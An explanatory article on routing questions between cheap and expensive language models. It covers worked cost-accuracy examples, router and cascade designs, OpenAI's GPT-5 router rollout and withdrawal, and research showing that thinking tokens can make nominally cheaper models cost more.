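| Policy | Accuracy | Average cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the small model | 82.0% | 1.0 | 81.0 |
| Always the large model | 91.6% | 10.0 | 81.6 |
| Perfect routing | 90.0% | 2.8 | 87.2 |
| Router wrong one time in five | 88.7% | 3.9 | 84.8 |
| Random choice at the same cost | 85.1% | 3.9 | 81.2 |

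Perfect routing is 1.6 points less accurate than always using the large model, but it costs 72% less. A router that is wrong about one question in five still does better than either model alone.

The router loses more by sending a hard question to the small model than by sending an easy one to the large model. The first mistake saves 9 units but loses 40 points of accuracy, worth 40 units, for a net loss of 31. The second uses 9 extra units for a gain worth 2, for a net loss of 7. The router should therefore favour the large model when a question's difficulty is unclear. With V at 100, it should use the large model whenever the estimated chance that a question is hard is above about 18%.

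Difficulty only roughly predicts how much the large model will improve accuracy, because both models may fail a hard question. Suppose half of the hard questions in the example were much harder, so that the small model got only 3% of them right and the large model 5%, while the other half stayed the same. A router that goes by difficulty would send the hardest questions to the large model, spending 9 extra units on each for a gain of 2 percentage points, which is no better than the return on the easy questions. Sending them to the small model instead would lower the average cost from 2.8 to 1.9 units and reduce accuracy by only 0.2 points.

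Item response theory, which rates model ability and question difficulty on one scale, predicts a similar pattern. If the small model has an ability of 0 and the large one an ability of 2, the large model's chance of answering correctly is higher by less than 2 percentage points at a difficulty of −4, by 46 points at a difficulty of 1, and by less than 2 points at a difficulty of 6.

### Simple questions with high stakes

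The value of a right answer also varies between questions and has little to do with their difficulty. A parent may ask how much of a medicine to give a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The answer takes a single multiplication, so a router based only on difficulty would choose the small model. But if a right answer is worth 10,000 units more than a wrong one, raising the chance of a right answer by 2 percentage points is worth 200 units, far more than the extra 9 units for the large model.

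The large model is still wrong 3% of the time in this example, an expected loss of 300 units, so an independent check that catches most errors could be worth much more than switching to the larger model.

It is hard for a router to detect from a question's wording how much is at stake, but the organisation that runs it may know. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) reviews systems including Arch-Router, which lets users write their own routing policies, such as sending legal summaries to one model and programming requests to another. Arch-Router uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model that takes the policies as input along with the question, so users can change the policies without retraining the model. A policy that sends every question about medicines to the strongest model would handle the parent's question correctly. However, a router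 of this size adds more delay and computation than a simple classifier.

### Predicting the gain from the question

Most routers choose a model before any model has answered, using only the question and perhaps a record of how each model did on earlier questions.

RouteLLM, for example, predicts how likely a strong model's answer is to beat a weak model's. It was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and on further comparisons judged by a language model. This prediction is closer than a difficulty rating to the gain from using the strong model, but people may prefer the strong model's wording on an easy question even when both answers are right.

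IRT-Router uses item response theory to predict the chance that each model will answer a question correctly. It estimates the model's ability from a description of the model, and the question's difficulty from the question's text. It then scores each model by combining this prediction with the model's cost, and picks the model with the best score.

Another system, UniRoute, groups similar past questions into clusters and measures each model's error rate in every cluster. It sends a new question to the model with the lowest error rate in the nearest cluster, after adjusting for cost. Adding a new model requires only testing it on the existing clusters, not retraining the router, which matters when providers release models every few weeks. However, every question in a cluster gets the same model, so a puzzle that resembles its neighbours but needs a different model will be sent to the wrong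 one.

A company that trains a router on its own records usually has only one answer per question, from whichever model handled it. In the worked example, a perfect router's records would show the small model right 95% of the time and the large one 70%. A new router trained naively on those records would treat the small model as better. This confuses the difficulty of the questions with the effect of the model, the same mistake that makes long answers look harmful. Moslem and Kelleher describe a statistical correction by Tsiourvas and colleagues that accounts for why each question went to each model.

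### Signals from the small model

A router can also use the small model's internal representation of the text. RouteLMT, a router for machine translation, estimates from this representation how much better the large model's translation would be, before the small model has written anything. Its developers call this difference the marginal gain, and it is the quantity that the routing rule requires.

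More often, routers measure how confident the small model is in its answer. When confidence is high, a router can reasonably keep that answer because the large model has little room to improve on it. But the large model may also fail on questions where the small model is unsure, so low confidence alone doesn't justify switching.

CP-Router uses a conventional model's confidence to decide whether a multiple-choice question needs a reasoning model. It takes the conventional model's probability for each option and keeps every option above a threshold, which it sets beforehand using questions with known answers. If only one option remains, CP-Router uses the conventional model's answer. If several remain, it sends the question to the reasoning model. For example, with a threshold of 20%, probabilities of 90%, 5%, 3% and 2% leave one option, so the conventional model's answer is used. Probabilities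 of 45%, 35%, 15% and 5% leave two, so the question goes to the reasoning model.

Moslem and Kelleher also report a comparison by Chuang and colleagues of eight ways to measure confidence in small models. Classifiers trained on a model's internal activity and measures based on its token probabilities worked best. Asking the model to state its confidence worked poorly, because the stated figures had little relation to accuracy. On the 20% of questions where the small models were most confident, they matched the large ones.

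That result allows only a modest saving if accuracy must not fall. If the small model costs 1 per question and the large model costs 10, sending a fifth of the questions to the small model lowers the average cost from 10 to 8.2. The average is 9, a saving of 10%, if the small model has to answer every question before the router can measure its confidence.

Confidence also fails to identify questions that a model gets wrong every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash in all 20 trials, so neither the question's apparent difficulty nor the agreement between answers would have revealed the error.

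### Cascades

A cascade runs a small model first and calls a large one only if the small model's answer looks inadequate. Starting a single model at low effort and then raising it is also a cascade, and it saves money if the effort is raised only when the earlier answer looks inadequate.

FrugalGPT, an early system by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, learns from training data which models to try and in what order, and uses the same list for every question. After each answer, a small language model scores the answer's reliability, given the question. If the score passes the threshold for that step, the user gets the answer. Otherwise the system tries the next model on the list.

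In the worked example, the small model gets 18% of questions wrong. A cascade with a perfect check would call the large model on exactly those questions, at an average cost of 1 + 0.18 × 10 = 2.8, the same as perfect routing. If the large model can answer everything the small one can, the cascade's accuracy is 91.6%, the same as always using the large model.

Real checks make mistakes. If the check misses 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, accuracy falls to 87.8% at a cost of 2.9. This is slightly less accurate than the router that is wrong one time in five, but it costs about a quarter less. Users whose questions reach the large model also have to wait for both models to answer.

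When the small model fails a question, a cascade passes it to the large model, even if the large model will fail too. Some systems therefore combine cascading with routing. CRE-Router first uses clusters to choose a cheap model that suits the question, then sends the question to a stronger model if the answer is poor.

### ChatGPT's router

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 to hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users as a group of models, with a router that chose among them for each message. Some of the models were quick and cheap, and others were slower and trained to reason. The router was meant to replace a menu of models that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a "very confusing mess", according to Goldman (2025) in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*.

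Users complained within days. Some missed older models removed at launch, many disliked having no control over which model answered, and some suspected OpenAI of misleading them. OpenAI restored an earlier model, GPT-4o, for some paying users and fixed routing faults. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routers, told Goldman that perfecting one can be as hard as building a recommendation system like Amazon's.

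The router increased the use of expensive models. Shortly after the launch, Altman said that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. If the same percentages applied to questions, and a reasoned answer cost ten times as much as a quick one, the average cost of a question would have risen by about half for free users and nearly doubled for Plus subscribers. The usage figures don't measure how often a reasoning model gave a better answer.

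Four months later, OpenAI withdrew the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* traces the change to a release note dated 11 December. Free and Go users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they selected Thinking from a menu.

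The accounts of why OpenAI did this differ:

- The release note, which Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default* reproduces, gives the reason as "to maximise choice".
- OpenAI told the magazine WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back once the technology improved.
- A person familiar with the matter said that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer.
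- The Decoder adds that sending more questions to expensive models costs OpenAI money.

These reasons are compatible, and all but the first fit the routing rule. For the user, a few points of accuracy on a casual question may not justify waiting several minutes. The rule also gives different results for the user and for OpenAI. A free user benefits from a better answer without paying for the computation, while OpenAI pays for it and benefits only if the user comes back. A router set to OpenAI's costs and benefits will therefore choose the small model more often than the user would like.

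The withdrawal also affected high-stakes questions, because the router had been sending messages that showed signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. OpenAI justified the change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests. In terms of the rule, OpenAI was claiming that switching models now improved these answers only slightly. If that claim is wrong, even a small gain would matter, because so much depends on these answers.

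### OpenAI's current advice

OpenAI now asks developers to choose a model for each kind of work. The table combines model descriptions from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the second of which was released with the newest models on 17 November 2026. The prices come from *OpenAI models* (Guinness, 2026).

| Model | Suggested use | Price per million tokens, input and output |
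|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | The hardest projects | $8 and $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Everyday work | $2 and $10 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Interpreting images, operating a computer, writing | $1 and $5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Focused tasks in large numbers | $0.10 and $0.50 |

For Terra, OpenAI advises starting at medium effort and raising it if the better quality is worth the extra time and tokens, which is the routing rule in words. In an earlier version of its guide, OpenAI told developers to compare GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra on their own tasks. This is sound advice because a general benchmark cannot measure the gain on a particular company's questions. The guide also describes how developers can keep the same model throughout a conversation and raise the effort for a difficult step or lower it for routine follow-ups, without losing the discount on text the model has already processed.

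Guinness is more cautious about the expensive models and says Astra is marginally better than Sol in most uses but costs four times as much.

For a 1,000-token answer, Luna's output costs 0.05 cents and Astra's costs 4 cents. If Astra is right 2 percentage points more often, it is worth using whenever a right answer is worth more than about $2, a threshold that much professional work would meet even on easy questions. Waiting time raises the threshold. If Astra took a minute longer and the user's time were worth $33.54 an hour, the delay would add 56 cents to the cost, and a right answer would have to be worth about $30.

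A cheap model can also come closer to an expensive one by thinking longer. In a guide to the earlier GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI writes that using a flagship model at its highest effort had usually been best for long tasks, but that Luna and Terra could now often match GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at a much lower cost if they used more computation. Hypha, a customer company, reports in the guide that Luna kept 98% of GPT-5.5's accuracy at extracting information from documents, at one-eighteenth of the cost. GPT-5.5 is then at most 2 points more accurate, and would be worth its price only if a correct extraction were worth at least 850 times the price of one from Luna. This is a testimonial in the provider's own guide, so the saving is probably a best case.

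### When the cheaper model costs more

All of these calculations need the cost of an answer, and a price list gives only the cost of a token. FrugalGPT, as Moon points out, treats the price of each question as known in advance. The three researchers behind it later tested how well list prices predict actual costs, with three others. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight models on 11,872 questions from nine tests, covering mathematics, science, programming, visual puzzles, open-ended chat and factual recall. They ranked the models by list price, adding the prices of a million input tokens and a million output tokens, and compared this with what each model actually cost:

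cost = input price × input tokens + output price × (thinking tokens + answer tokens)

The last column covers MMLU-Pro, a test on many academic subjects, from which the researchers used 3,000 questions.

| Model | List price | Cost of all nine tests | Cost of MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | $768 | $74 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | $527 | $35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | $1,169 | $110 |
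| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off | $6.00 | $37 | $8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3.60 | $290 | $44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | $643 | $219 |
| GPT-5 Mini | $2.25 | $53 | $7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | $1.50 | $23 | $5 |

Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below GPT-5.2's but cost 22% more overall, and six times as much on MMLU-Pro. In March 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared every pair of eight models on nine tests, and the model with the lower list price cost more in 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%). The share rose to 32% in their revised version in May, which used 12 tests, including tasks for agents.

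Thinking tokens account for most of the reversals. Across the nine tests, Gemini 3 Flash used 208 million thinking tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 used 24 million. On one contest problem, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash reached the right answer by the same method and wrote final answers of similar length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini used 11,749. At list prices, GPT-5.2's output cost 1.4 cents and Gemini's cost 3.7 cents. When the researchers excluded the cost of thinking, the average number of reversals per test fell from 6.1 to 1.8. In the revised version, they identify a second cause for agents, which is that one model may take ten times as many turns as another on the same task.

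The headline share of reversals makes list prices look less reliable than they are. Of the 55 reversals in the March version, 25 involve Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model with thinking turned off. Another 16 are between models with almost the same price (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, or Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash). When the list prices of two thinking models differed by half or more, the one with the lower list price cost more to run in 14 of 171 comparisons, or 8%. Those cases could still be expensive, as with Gemini 3 Flash.

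A router also needs to weigh cost against quality, but Moon notes that the study analyses the two separately and runs each model at a single reasoning setting. A model that cost more may therefore also have given more correct answers.

Newer models show the same effect. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) reports that a drawing cost 13.69 cents from Sol at max effort and 11.55 cents from Astra at high effort, although Astra's tokens cost four times as much. Sol's drawing cost 2.41 cents at high effort, so the higher effort setting made Sol more expensive than Astra. Each figure comes from a single run.

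An expensive model can also become cheaper to run if it uses fewer tokens. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Its list price is only 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, and its discounted price for repeated input is only 60% lower, so it must also have used fewer tokens.

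### Predicting the cost of one question

A router needs to predict the cost of a question before sending it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried three methods. Using each model's average cost for every question gave an average error of 3.98 cents. Taking question length into account barely lowered the error, to 3.94 cents, while using the costs of the five most similar past questions lowered it to 3.06 cents. The last method explained 54% of the variation in cost for Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking off, 10% for GPT-5.2 and almost none for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

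Part of the variation in thinking tokens has nothing to do with the question. The researchers ran three models six times on each of the same 60 contest problems and compared the most and fewest thinking tokens a model used on each problem. On average, the highest count was 2.6 times the lowest. The ratio reached 9.7 for GPT-5 Mini but never exceeded 2.9 for GPT-5.2 or 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that this randomness limits how well anyone can predict the cost of a single question. It matters less for routing, because the routing rule needs only the expected cost, and a service that answers thousands of questions pays close to the average for each. It is a bigger problem for someone with a fixed budget for one task, or for a service that tries to estimate a model's cost from one trial per question.

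### When the small model overthinks

A router sends easy questions to the small model, and overthinking raises that model's cost most on these questions, relative to what they need. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared an earlier generation of models and found that open ones typically used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, but up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. A model that used 10 times as many tokens, at a tenth of the price per token, would save nothing.

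The next table shows the worked example with a higher cost for the small model's answers to easy questions. Accuracy stays the same, so the overthinking is pure waste.

| Small model's cost on an easy question | Average cost of perfect routing | Large model worthwhile on easy questions if V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 450 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 250 |
| 8 | 8.4 | 100 |
| 12 | 11.6 | 0 |

At a cost of 12 units per question, the small model is more expensive and less accurate than the large one. A router that still relied on list prices would spend 11.6 units per question and reach 90.0% accuracy, while using the large model every time would cost 10 units and reach 91.6%. If thinking also changed some of the small model's right answers to wrong ones, the large model would become worthwhile sooner.

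Such high reasoning costs are common when models think. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that thinking tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost across the runs it examined with reasoning turned on, so in most of those runs the length of the thinking affected the bill far more than the length of the answer. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA, the share rose from 76.7% at high effort to 85.5% at extra high.

A better router would treat each combination of model and effort setting as a separate option, as Moon does when comparing costs. It would then choose the option with the highest

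accuracy × V − expected cost

Suppose a small model answers an easy question correctly 94.5% of the time without thinking, at a cost of 1, and 95% of the time with thinking, at a cost of 8. A large model with thinking is right 97% of the time, at a cost of 10. If a correct answer is worth 100 (V = 100), expected value minus cost is 93.5 for the small model without thinking and 87 for each of the other two options. A router that could choose only between the two models with thinking on would miss the best option.
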